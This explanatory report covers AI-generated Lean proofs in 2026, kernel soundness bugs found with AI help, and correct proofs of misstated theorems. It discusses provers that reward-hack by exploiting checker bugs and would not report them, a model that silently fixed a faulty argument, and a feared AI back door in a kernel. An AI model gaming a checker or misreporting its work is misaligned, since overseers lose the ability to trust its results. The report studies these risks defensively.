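The same methods have produced proofs of previously unproved statements. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a Lean-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The result implies that the permanent, a function of a table of numbers, has no efficient formula made of additions and multiplications.

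According to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and another 17 hours, about a fifth as long, to formalise it in Lean. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that the published result was narrower than the announcement had suggested. The proof shows that a fluid can reach infinite speed when a smooth outside force acts on it. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved the case without an outside force, also with a great deal of help from AI. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) had already noted in September that Lean played a major role in both projects.

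A list of ten proofs shows that a system can prove at least ten hard theorems. To work out its success rate, we also need to know how many problems it tried, since the ten proofs could have come from ten attempts or ten thousand. Announcements tend to focus on the problems the system solved.

OpenAI's October release is more informative. By Leech and colleagues' count, it covers about 9% of the roughly 4,000 open problems the model tried, and the share with complete Lean proofs is smaller. Xena counts 290 theorems with at least some Lean code, but in about 38 of these the code omits the paper's main theorem.

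A 9% success rate is extraordinary for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. But the rate depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems and how much computing time it allowed for each, so it isn't an estimate of the model's chance of solving some other open problem. It also doesn't show which kinds of problem the model fails to solve. To show that, a developer would have to publish the unsolved problems along with the solved ones, as happened with the 2024 Olympiad result, where both failures were in combinatorics.

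### What a failed search means

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Such failures are rarely published, and Anthropic probably published this one because the attempt had improved a long-standing result on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a proof than before, but three months later Alpöge and Claude proved it.

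So the failure in August was no sign that the hypothesis was false or unprovable. Provability is only semi-decidable, so an unsuccessful search never settles the matter, however long it runs. We can still ask how much a failure should change our opinion. Suppose we think that a statement has an 80% chance of being provable, and that the prover finds proofs for 10% of provable statements of this kind. If it finds nothing, the chance that the statement is provable becomes

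    (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 0.78

The failure lowers the probability that the statement is true by only two points. If the prover could prove 95% of true statements of this kind, the same calculation would give a probability of about 17%, and the failure would be strong evidence that the statement is false. This is why failure on a routine lemma often means that the lemma is false or that somebody forgot an assumption. Nobody knows the prover's success rate on famous open problems, but it is probably low.

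Lean can check a counterexample or a proof of a statement's negation, and either is better evidence that the statement is false than a failed search for a proof. AlphaProof looks for both proofs and disproofs. When it finds neither, the statement may still be true, false or impossible to settle from Lean's axioms.

### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Until recently, verifying a substantial program took experts years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Verifying CompCert, a compiler for the C language, took about three person-years and 42,000 lines.

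In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Claude proved security properties of the libraries' compiled code (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. A fuzz test for an image-reading library, for example, is a short program that takes arbitrary bytes and passes them to the library as if they were an image. If the program crashes, the library has a bug.

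A fuzz test, which runs a program on millions of inputs, is easy to turn into a formal statement. Claude had to prove that the program behaves properly on every input below 64 megabytes. There are roughly 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, too many to test. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), behaving properly means exiting normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Taken literally, exiting normally includes halting, so the proofs would also settle a halting question for each of the 239 test programs.

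The proofs run to about 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). A program with 18,000 machine instructions has 600,000 lines of Rocq, or about 33 lines per instruction (OpenNET, 2026, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*). While writing the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One bug, in the widely used library libexpat, let certain inputs write past the end of a block of memory.

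A program with such a bug cannot be proved safe, so Claude had to patch it first. The theorem then applies only to the patched version and does not protect people who still run the old one.

The guarantee is also much weaker than seL4's. The seL4 proof shows that the system does what its specification requires, whereas a library that turned every picture upside down without crashing would satisfy the property Claude proved. The proofs also cover only the code that the test programs can reach, and they assume that the program is single-threaded. The project shows that this kind of proof now takes far less human labour, but not that the 123 libraries are as trustworthy as seL4. For one piece of software, the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib, Claude proved a stronger property by checking the code against the published standard for the format.

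Because the proofs are about compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler. But the code was compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors with a fairly simple instruction set. Most servers and many laptops use x86 processors, and the same library compiled for x86 is a different sequence of instructions that needs its own, harder proof. Two security companies have used AI models and expert guidance to produce a proof that covers the whole run of an x86 program on Linux, including the standard C library (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

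The number 123 is a count of successes. To estimate how often Claude could verify a library someone gave it, we would also need to know how many libraries it started but didn't finish, and how Anthropic chose the libraries.

### A project that publishes its coverage

In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. The model tested each translation against CPython on tens of thousands of inputs and proved statements about it. Andrews and Zhang count a function as finished only after a second agent has reviewed and accepted the work, and they report progress in a way that shows what is unfinished.

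By 9 November 2026 the agents had completed 4,071 functions, or 16% of CPython. The share ranged from 100% for the grammar rules to 9% for the standard library, and was 35% for the built-in types. The 18,898 theorems and lemmas leave the other 84% of CPython uncovered. No agent had started on some of that code, so these figures measure the agents' progress rather than their ability.

The work also produced 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55 of them let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. To prove something about a function, an agent has to specify what the function does in every odd case, and bugs tend to survive in those cases.

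The theorems are about the Lean copies, whereas Anthropic's library proofs are about the machine code. If a copy differs from the C code on an input that nobody tested, a correct theorem about the copy may not hold for the real program. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue more generally, in *The proof is in the spec*, that projects that leave the whole formalisation to an AI system are very effective at finding bugs but don't establish that the code is correct. Their employer sells verification services, but the argument holds regardless. A bug report is easy to confirm by running the program, and it is useful even if the copy is imperfect.

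### Testing a verified compression program

lean-zip is a version of zlib that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems states that if we compress any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompress it, we get the original data back. The code and the proof are in the same language, so this theorem is about the program itself and not about a copy.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a verified version of zlib that agents had written in Lean. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent looking for bugs wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105,823,818 runs, and wrote 48 files modelled on attacks that had worked against other versions of zlib. It found no memory errors in the Lean code, which is an excellent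 result for this kind of software.

It did find two other faults. The first was in lean-zip's code for opening ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A ZIP file records how large its contents are, and lean-zip used this number without checking it against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded content size of several exabytes made the program request more memory than the computer had, and crash.

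The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory, computing the sum with 64-bit numbers. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read a practically unlimited amount of data into that space, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. A small, specially made ZIP file was enough to trigger this.

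Researchers saw the same pattern in 2011, when they tested CompCert with randomly generated programs and found bugs in its unverified parts but none in the verified optimisation steps. Proofs seem to work very well on the code they cover, so attackers and testers will find most of the remaining faults in the code around it. For lean-zip, that includes the C++ runtime, which every proof about a running Lean program assumes to be correct. The overflow was present in every version of Lean up to April 2026, and it affected fully verified programs as much as unverified ones.

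## Errors found in proof checkers

The overflow in Lean's runtime was in the software around the kernel. People can accept proofs from a source they don't trust only if the kernel rejects every bad one, and they usually believe it does because a kernel is small enough to get right. In 2026, AI systems turned out to be good at finding cases where a kernel accepts a bad proof. Between 22 July and 21 August, Lean's developers released fixes for nine faults that could have caused Lean to accept a false theorem, and AI had helped find most of them.

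### What a kernel checks

When a proof's tactics have finished, Lean has the whole proof as one expression with every step explicit. The kernel checks that each step follows a rule of Lean's logic and that the result proves the stated theorem.

The kernel also has to check definitions, because a bad definition can produce a contradiction even if every proof step is correct. Suppose we define a "refuter" as any method for turning a refuter into a proof of 0 = 1. Applying any refuter to itself would then give a proof of 0 = 1. The method of applying a refuter to itself is therefore a refuter, and applying this method to itself proves 0 = 1. Lean's kernel rejects this definition, but the rules for which definitions are safe are complicated, and several of the 2026 faults were in the code that applies them.

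A single false theorem is enough to prove anything. Suppose a kernel has accepted a proof of 0 = 1, and let P be any statement. Then "0 = 1 or P" is also a theorem, because its first half is. Ordinary arithmetic proves that 0 is not 1, so P follows. The same argument proves the opposite of P. A soundness bug in an obscure part of the kernel is therefore as dangerous as one in its arithmetic, at least if the prover has found it.

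Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks that Lean's kernel does too much. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) contrasts Lean with systems such as HOL Light, whose kernel contains a little logic and very few axioms. Users of those systems get data types and recursive functions by proving that they exist, outside the kernel, so a mistake there can't create a contradiction. Lean's kernel has rules for such definitions built in. Paulson concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, but the Lean bug he was writing about was in the kind of code he would have kept out of the kernel.

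### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin, the founder of bbchallenge, used Claude Opus 4.6 to search for soundness bugs. He found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. The failed search of Lean's kernel was weak evidence that it had no such bugs, and the models were improving quickly.

The first Lean fix came on 22 July. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found the bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A proof could exploit it only by running a program in the same process as the kernel. Lean lets proof files contain such programs so that mathematicians can add notation and tactics, and a malicious program already had more direct ways to cheat. For proofs from a dishonest source, Lean's developers recommend Comparator, a tool that runs the untrusted file in a sandbox, which limits what a program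 can reach, and exports the finished proof as plain data. It then checks that data against a trusted copy of the statement. The bug did not affect Comparator.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel for Lean that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of a falsehood and reported the bug.

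*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's chief architect, traces the false proof to two unrelated mistakes. Lean's kernel discarded part of a certain kind of definition without checking it. Nanoda checked that part, but a week-old version of nanoda failed to check a name in another kind of expression. Kumar's proof used the part that Lean's kernel discarded to hold an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug and a fix was available, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof.

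Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggested instead that models strong enough to find such bugs had just become available. The release notes from Lean (2026) confirm that this bug got past even Comparator.

The episode has no bearing on the conjecture, since the same bug would have let someone "prove" it true just as easily. The bug is real, but Kumar had a commercial reason to publish the disproof. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a wager between two verification specialists, describes it as a cheeky part of his company's launch. The company uses Candle, a version of HOL Light with a proof of its own correctness, which Kumar helped to write.

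### The August bug hunt

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The release notes of 10 and 21 August (Lean, 2026) describe what this and other searches found. The table combines these findings with the two July fixes.

| Release | Fault | Location | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Missing check on one kind of declaration | Kernel code | Comparator |
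| 28 July | Unchecked part of a definition (Collatz) | Kernel code | Current nanoda |
| 10 August | Two more gaps in the checks | Kernel code | Nanoda for both, Comparator for one |
| 10 August | Fault in the handling of modules | Module system | Nanoda or Comparator |
| 21 August | Stored results that depended on the order of earlier checks | Kernel code | Nanoda |
| 21 August | Faulty test for whether an expression is a proposition | Kernel code | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
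| 21 August | Overflowing counter | Runtime | Nanoda |
| 21 August | Bugs in old versions of GMP | Arithmetic library | Kernels that don't use GMP |

The August notes also list one possible soundness bug and several changes that make the kernel stricter as a precaution. People found the nine bugs in about a month of unusually intense searching, so the count doesn't measure how often bugs appear.

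A harmless-looking shortcut caused the fault with stored results. The kernel often has to determine whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test is sound but incomplete, so it sometimes fails to confirm that equal expressions are equal. To save time, the kernel stored its positive results and combined them. If it had confirmed that a equals b and b equals c, it treated a and c as equal without testing them. This is valid mathematics, but it made the result for a and c depend on what the kernel had checked before. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to construct two different proofs of a falsehood.

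### Errors in the logic, the code and the machinery

None of these nine faults was a contradiction in Lean's logic. De Moura classifies the Collatz bug as a programming mistake, and the others can also be fixed in the code. There are good reasons to trust the logic itself. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner showed how to translate standard set theory into a type theory related to Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms. If set theory with those axioms is consistent, so is that version of the type theory.

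Such results are about a logic on paper, but the kernel is a C++ program. One of the two bettors, a Lean programmer named Thomas, complains that Lean lacks a complete written type theory separate from "whatever the kernel accepts". Without one, people can't always tell whether a surprising result is a bug or part of the theory.

Faults in the software the kernel relies on can corrupt it even if its own code is correct. Lean counts how many places refer to each object in memory, so that it can reuse the memory when the count reaches zero. This count had only 32 bits, so a program could make it overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Lean might then reuse memory that the kernel was still using, and an attacker could exploit this to prove a false statement. The kernel also relies on GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers, and some official versions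 of Lean included an old copy with errors.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) showed a tiny bogus proof next to the blue tick marks that normally indicate success. Trail of Bits, a security company, had found the problem while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. The error was in a basic function that extracts part of a text, not in the kernel this time, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to the one released on 21 August.

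### Running several kernels

Paulson wrote in July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Lean stores complete proofs so that other programs can recheck them, which he compared to towing a spare car that also breaks down when you need it.

The August results count partly against Paulson's statement. Nanoda rejected the false proofs that exploited Selsam's first batch of bugs, and both proofs that exploited the stored results. But people already knew these proofs were false when they ran nanoda on them. As far as the release notes and postmortem show, nobody discovered a bug because nanoda and Lean gave different results on a proof they believed, so his statement may still be literally true.

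On 1 August de Moura wrote that checking with an independent kernel worked, since fooling both kernels had required two distinct bugs. Three weeks later, a faulty test for propositions let a false proof through both the official kernel and Nanoda without a second bug. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean, a third kernel, does not have this fault, but it did have the Collatz bug because its treatment of definitions is a port of the official code. Different programming languages and authors therefore didn't guarantee different mistakes.

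Since October, Lean has included a command that exports a proof and rechecks it with the official kernel in a sandbox. In its strictest mode, the command accepts a proof only if it passes six checkers: the official kernel, a version of that kernel that stops if it detects memory corruption, nanoda, lean4lean and two new kernels.

### Kernels with a proof of consistency

The new kernels, con-leche and con-ron, are a more ambitious repair. Claude wrote con-leche in Lean, under Breitner's heavy supervision, and proved in Lean that it is consistent. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts is true in a certain model built from sets. Since 0 = 1 is false in that model, con-leche can't accept a proof of it. A mistake like the one behind the Collatz disproof would have made the theorem impossible to prove. De Moura made a similar point in August about lean4lean, whose verification was unfinished.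 He expected that trying to verify the code that contained the Collatz bug would have exposed it.

The theorem covers con-leche's algorithm but not the compiler that turns it into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and the verification tool Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both Lean and Rust in the same way, which de Moura considers very unlikely.

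The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so who checks the official kernel? *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) includes this regress among three objections to automated proof. DeMillo and Lipton have argued since 1979 that people come to believe a proof by reading and criticising it. The regress is real, since we still have to assume that the set theory is consistent and that the official kernel made no mistake on this particular proof. But the second assumption is much weaker than assuming the kernel would correctly check any proof that anyone submits, because the consistency proof is one fixed text that people can study for years and recheck with other kernels.

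According to Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, asked how we could show that AI systems that helped to scan Lean's kernel had not left a hidden flaw or back door in it. The consistency theorem partly answers this for con-leche. A back door that let con-leche accept 0 = 1 would contradict the theorem, so Claude would also have had to trick the official kernel into accepting a false proof of it. Patches to the official C++ kernel have no such theorem, so people have to review them in the ordinary way.

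Con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib, and checks the library's 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds on eight threads. If the time grew in proportion to length, a billion lines would take about 11 hours. Speed is less of an obstacle to using these kernels than the current tools, which have to export the entire project and check it again from the start, even after a small change. De Moura wants more compact files and a way to recheck only what is new, because members of the Lean community are already proposing libraries of more than a billion lines.

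Adding more kernels also doesn't help when a theorem states the wrong thing. Karazoupis (2026) showed in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that in December all six kernel checks accepted a theorem that looked like Goldbach's conjecture but was much weaker.

### A search that is rewarded for acceptance

Mathematicians had used Lean for years without running into most of these bugs. The chance of a false proof getting through by accident is therefore probably tiny, and a second kernel makes it smaller. These estimates don't apply to a prover whose training rewards it whenever the kernel accepts, because that training also rewards false proofs that exploit a bug.

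Suppose one proof attempt in a billion triggers a soundness bug. A person who submits 1,000 honest proofs has about a one-in-a-million chance of being misled. A prover that makes ten billion attempts during training will trigger the bug about ten times, and the kernel will accept some false proofs. Training then makes the steps in those proofs more likely. Because any statement follows from a proof of 0 = 1, the prover can reuse the same steps on every later problem. Its error rate could climb from one in a billion to nearly 100% without any change to the kernel.

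False statements make a prover more likely to exploit faults in the proof checker. A large collection of machine-translated problems will contain some, and because they have no valid proof, the prover can earn the reward for them only by exploiting a fault.

Adding a second kernel helps less than multiplying the two error rates would suggest. If each of two kernels independently accepted one faulty proof in 1,000, both would accept only one in a million. But a search that can query both kernels can look for the faulty proofs that both accept. Kumar's disproof combined a different bug from each kernel, so it did not need a bug that they shared. Every additional kernel still makes the search harder, because a proof that exploits a bug in one must also be accepted by the others. How much harder depends on which bugs remain, which nobody knows.

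In May 2025, before most of these bugs came to light, Jason Rute warned on the Lean community's chat that AI trained by reinforcement learning could easily find loopholes in Lean and learn to apply them repeatedly. He cited a case involving DeepSeek as a subtle example of Lean being tricked. In December 2025 he told the community that AI had so far rarely exploited Lean's quirks.

The 2026 incidents are better evidence of what AI systems can do than of what they will do unprompted. Hulin and Selsam were looking for bugs with the models' help. Max, the other bettor, points out that it's unclear whether OpenAI found all of its bugs deliberately or noticed some when a model cheated in training. None of the release notes or postmortems describes a prover discovering a kernel bug while it was supposed to be proving something else, but with models this capable, it would be rash to assume that this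 will continue.

Developers can detect faults in a proof checker by including statements they know to be false among the training problems. If the checker accepts a proof of one, it has a fault. Discarding every model that produces such a proof could leave models that exploit faults only on other problems. Repairing the checker's kernel before training continues is safer, but it removes only the faults that the false statements have revealed.

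### How quickly the faults were fixed, and what they affected

Lean's developers can reply that the system worked. They fixed the Collatz bug an hour after Gopinathan reported it and released the fix the same day. Only special programs that pass declarations straight to the kernel could reach the bugs behind the Collatz disproof and Selsam's first batch, and ordinary proofs have no reason to do that. Since then, con-leche has checked all of Mathlib.

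That last fact is strong evidence that the bugs did not affect the mathematics in Mathlib, most of which people wrote without trying to deceive anyone. Xena describes two opposite reactions to Lean's troubles. One is that any theorem with Lean code is certainly correct, and the other is that Lean checks now mean little. The Mathlib result is strong evidence against the second.

The speed of the repairs is less reassuring. The one-hour repair time is counted from Gopinathan's report, but the false disproof had been public for three days by then, and the bug had existed for longer. A follow-up that made the same part of the kernel stricter reached a stable release only on 21 August. More importantly, a quick fix limits the damage only from known bugs, and a model that had learned to exploit an unknown one would not report it. AI-written proofs that passed both Lean and nanoda before 21 August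 also need rechecking with current versions, because both kernels then shared the faulty test for propositions.

### Whether people would notice a false proof

Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether people can still catch flawed proofs that pass a proof checker. Max wins if, within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, and its flaw goes undiscovered for at least 48 hours. Either a kernel exploit or a subtly misstated theorem would count. Max expects this to happen because reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and Lean is an attractive environment for training models.

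Thomas also expects models to cheat, but he thinks the Lean community will detect it. Comparator reduces an attack to a file of plain data, which cannot run any code, and people can inspect that file in many ways. A false proof has to look normal in all of them, and the Collatz disproof did not. When someone writes its malformed definition out as ordinary Lean code and has Lean read it back, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Reviewers of the disproof, including Claude, could tell that it was a cheat.

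This is persuasive for a proof that people have a reason to doubt. A 13-million-line proof is a harder case, and Thomas worries about small exploits inside very large packages. The bet also covers only proofs that experts discuss. Experts would notice a disproof of the Collatz conjecture within hours, but they probably wouldn't notice a false lemma about a buffer size deep in a machine-written proof that some program is safe. Thomas could win the bet while such lemmas went unnoticed.

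## Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Even a kernel without bugs can only confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement that comes with it. It cannot check whether that statement means what its readers think it means, because the intended meaning exists only in people's minds and in ordinary prose.

### Fermat's Last Theorem with zeros

Kevin Buzzard gives a small example on his blog, Xena. In ordinary notation it is:

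    for all natural numbers a, b, c and n:  if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides are 0. Lean still compiles the statement, since a false statement can be well formed.

This mistake would do little damage. Nobody can prove a false statement unless the kernel has a bug, so people would get suspicious when every attempt at a proof failed. Mistakes that weaken a statement are more dangerous. Suppose the author had required a, b and c to be positive but typed n = 3 instead of n ≥ 3. The result would be a true statement that mathematicians could already prove in the eighteenth century. Lean would accept a proof of it, and a reader who saw only the theorem's name and the tick mark would think the proof covered every n.

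### A Goldbach theorem proved with 3 + 3

The misleading Goldbach theorem that passed six kernel checks in December 2026 contains a weakening of this kind. Karazoupis started from the claim that for every even number n from 6 upwards, there are odd primes p and q with p + q = n. He then replaced the equation with

    (p + q) − n = 0

In ordinary arithmetic this is the same condition, but subtraction in Lean has to return a natural number here, so it stops at zero, and 6 − 20 is 0. The new condition therefore only requires p + q to be at most n. The primes 3 and 3 satisfy it for every n in the theorem, so the proof is trivial.

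Everything else was in order. Karazoupis used Lean's standard definition of a prime, added no axioms and left no gaps in the proof. Lean's subtraction rule is a documented convention, not a bug. When he checked the pair 3 and 3 against 999,998 even numbers, it added up to the right total only for n = 6.

The experiment shows that extra kernels don't protect against this kind of mistake. He made the mistake on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often people or AI systems make such mistakes by accident.

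### Statements with thousands of lines of definitions

Buzzard recommends asking two questions before trusting AI-generated Lean code that is meant to prove a theorem. The first is whether the formal statement matches the informal one, and the second is whether the code compiles. A Lean expert can usually answer the first easily, but it becomes hard when the statement uses concepts that aren't yet in Mathlib, the community's carefully reviewed library. A recent formalization of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code just to state it.

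The classification of finite simple groups shows how a statement can depend on so many lines of code. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, like the rotations of a cube, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. It fits in one sentence, but the list includes 26 "sporadic" groups that fit no general pattern, and each needs its own definition, which uses other definitions. In Axiom's formalisation, the file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines, about 5,600 of which affect what the statement means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

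He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. It is good evidence against some errors. If somebody had defined one of the sporadic groups incorrectly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But the proof is no evidence against a definition so broad that it lets in extra groups, because that error would make the theorem weaker and at least as easy to prove.

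### The Lean code in OpenAI's October release

OpenAI's October release consisted of 722 papers on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Buzzard writes that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, which would be about 325, but he also counts 290 theorems with Lean code. The figures probably differ because one counts papers and the other counts theorems. There are nearly twice as many papers as problems, so two papers can be about the same theorem and share its code. The 45% may also be a loose estimate, since 290 is 40% of 722.

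In about 38 of the 290 cases (13%), the code leaves out the paper's main theorem, but OpenAI had never said the code included it. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement in itself. His impression is that OpenAI published while some formalisations were still incomplete.

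He has no reason to think the other statements are wrong, but he complains that nobody had checked them systematically by 12 November. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew because of a sign error had no Lean code.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this an appeal to authority and doesn't claim to know a result is true until he has studied the argument. That standard is reasonable for a mathematician who wants to understand a theorem, but it would be hard to apply to 722 papers whose results took OpenAI's models an average of three hours each.

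### Lean proofs that differ from the written proof

Studying the argument raises another problem, because the written proof and the Lean proof may not be the same argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that

    x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0  whenever x ≥ −1

They wrote a faulty proof that factorises the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong because at x = 0 it equals −1, while the original equals 1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). So Lean has checked a proof of the theorem, but the written argument is still wrong.

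This is to be expected if the only test is whether Lean accepts the result. A model that follows a faulty argument will fail, but it will pass if it repairs the fault without reporting it.

Bastounis and colleagues found two such differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations:

- One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a certain function by using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest lemma in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker than the one in the paper.
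- The paper and the Lean code give different bounds on a term that involves the fluid's pressure, and they derive them by different methods. The Lean version includes a measure of how sharply the velocity varies, which the paper's bound does not need.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean code doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct, and that the written proof needs ordinary peer review. They are right, and the same applies to any written proof that nobody has compared with its Lean version. But this doesn't weaken the case for the theorem. The Lean proof is a complete argument regardless of what the paper contains, and they accept that it establishes the theorem. They also don't claim that the written proof has an error.

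OpenAI describes the code in its *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository as formalising the results in the papers. This description leaves open whether the code follows the papers' proofs line by line. The main result is that for every positive viscosity, there are a smooth starting state and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time.

Even if that formal statement is faithful, people can disagree about whether proving it answers the right question. The official wording of the prize problem allows an outside force. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported that the proof seemed eligible for the million-dollar prize, but only through a controversial loophole, presumably the outside force. If so, the loophole was in the problem's official wording, and no translation into Lean could have closed it.

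### The theorem that translation is harder than halting

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. In their example, a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which a particular equation p(n, x, y, …) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if such an n exists. The equation x + y − n = 0, for example, has a solution for every n (x = n and y = 0), so no n satisfies the definition. A careless translation into Lean would still pass, because Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. That makes r equal to 1, and Lean will confirm that 2² = 1 + 2 + 1.

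A translator that never makes this mistake has to determine whether n exists. No algorithm can do this for every equation, even with an imaginary device that answers every halting question correctly. We could use the device to find out whether the equation has a solution for any particular n, but we might have to check infinitely many values of n. Bastounis and colleagues use more elaborate definitions to make the question as hard as they like, and they summarise the result as showing that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem".

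The proof turns programs into equations, so that the equation has a solution for n exactly when the program halts on input n. An n for which the equation has no solution then exists if and only if the program runs forever on at least one input. Termination provers try to determine whether such an input exists. This problem is harder in general than the halting problem, yet the best prover settled most of SV-COMP's termination programs. So the proof is another worst-case result, and it doesn't show how often a translator will fail on the mathematics that people write.

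It also assumes that the translator must always either translate the text or declare that it can't be translated. A translator could instead output "unknown", or write the missing fact into the theorem as an explicit assumption ("if such an n exists, then …") and leave the reader to decide whether the assumption is true. The common mistakes, such as forgetting that Lean's natural numbers include 0, have nothing to do with undecidability.

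### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

In 2026, people on both sides of a mathematical dispute had Lean code that compiled. Mathematicians can build a certain algebra from an infinite group. In the early 1980s, Alain Connes conjectured that for a class of especially rigid groups, this algebra determines the group. OpenAI's August release of ten results included a disproof that gives an infinite family of different groups with the same algebra.

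In September theHigherGeometer quoted the abstract of a paper that called the disproof invalid and the conjecture still open. The author had traced the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's Lean code, reported two independent failures, and formalised both in Lean without gaps.

If Lean's logic is consistent, it can't prove both that a construction works and that it fails. So unless one side had hit a kernel bug, at least one of the two Lean developments must have proved something other than what its author described. Recompiling the code could not show which one.

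Zhou's *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (2026), published in August, had already settled the main question with an independent counterexample. It was found mainly by GPT-5.6 Sol and other AI tools under his guidance, and he had assembled a first manuscript by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. Both constructions use the fact that a group's algebra does not determine all of the group's structure. In OpenAI's basic pair, one group has an element that must be applied four times to get back to the start, and the other has no such element, so the groups differ although their algebras match. Zhou builds both of his groups from the same two parts and changes only how one part acts on the other.

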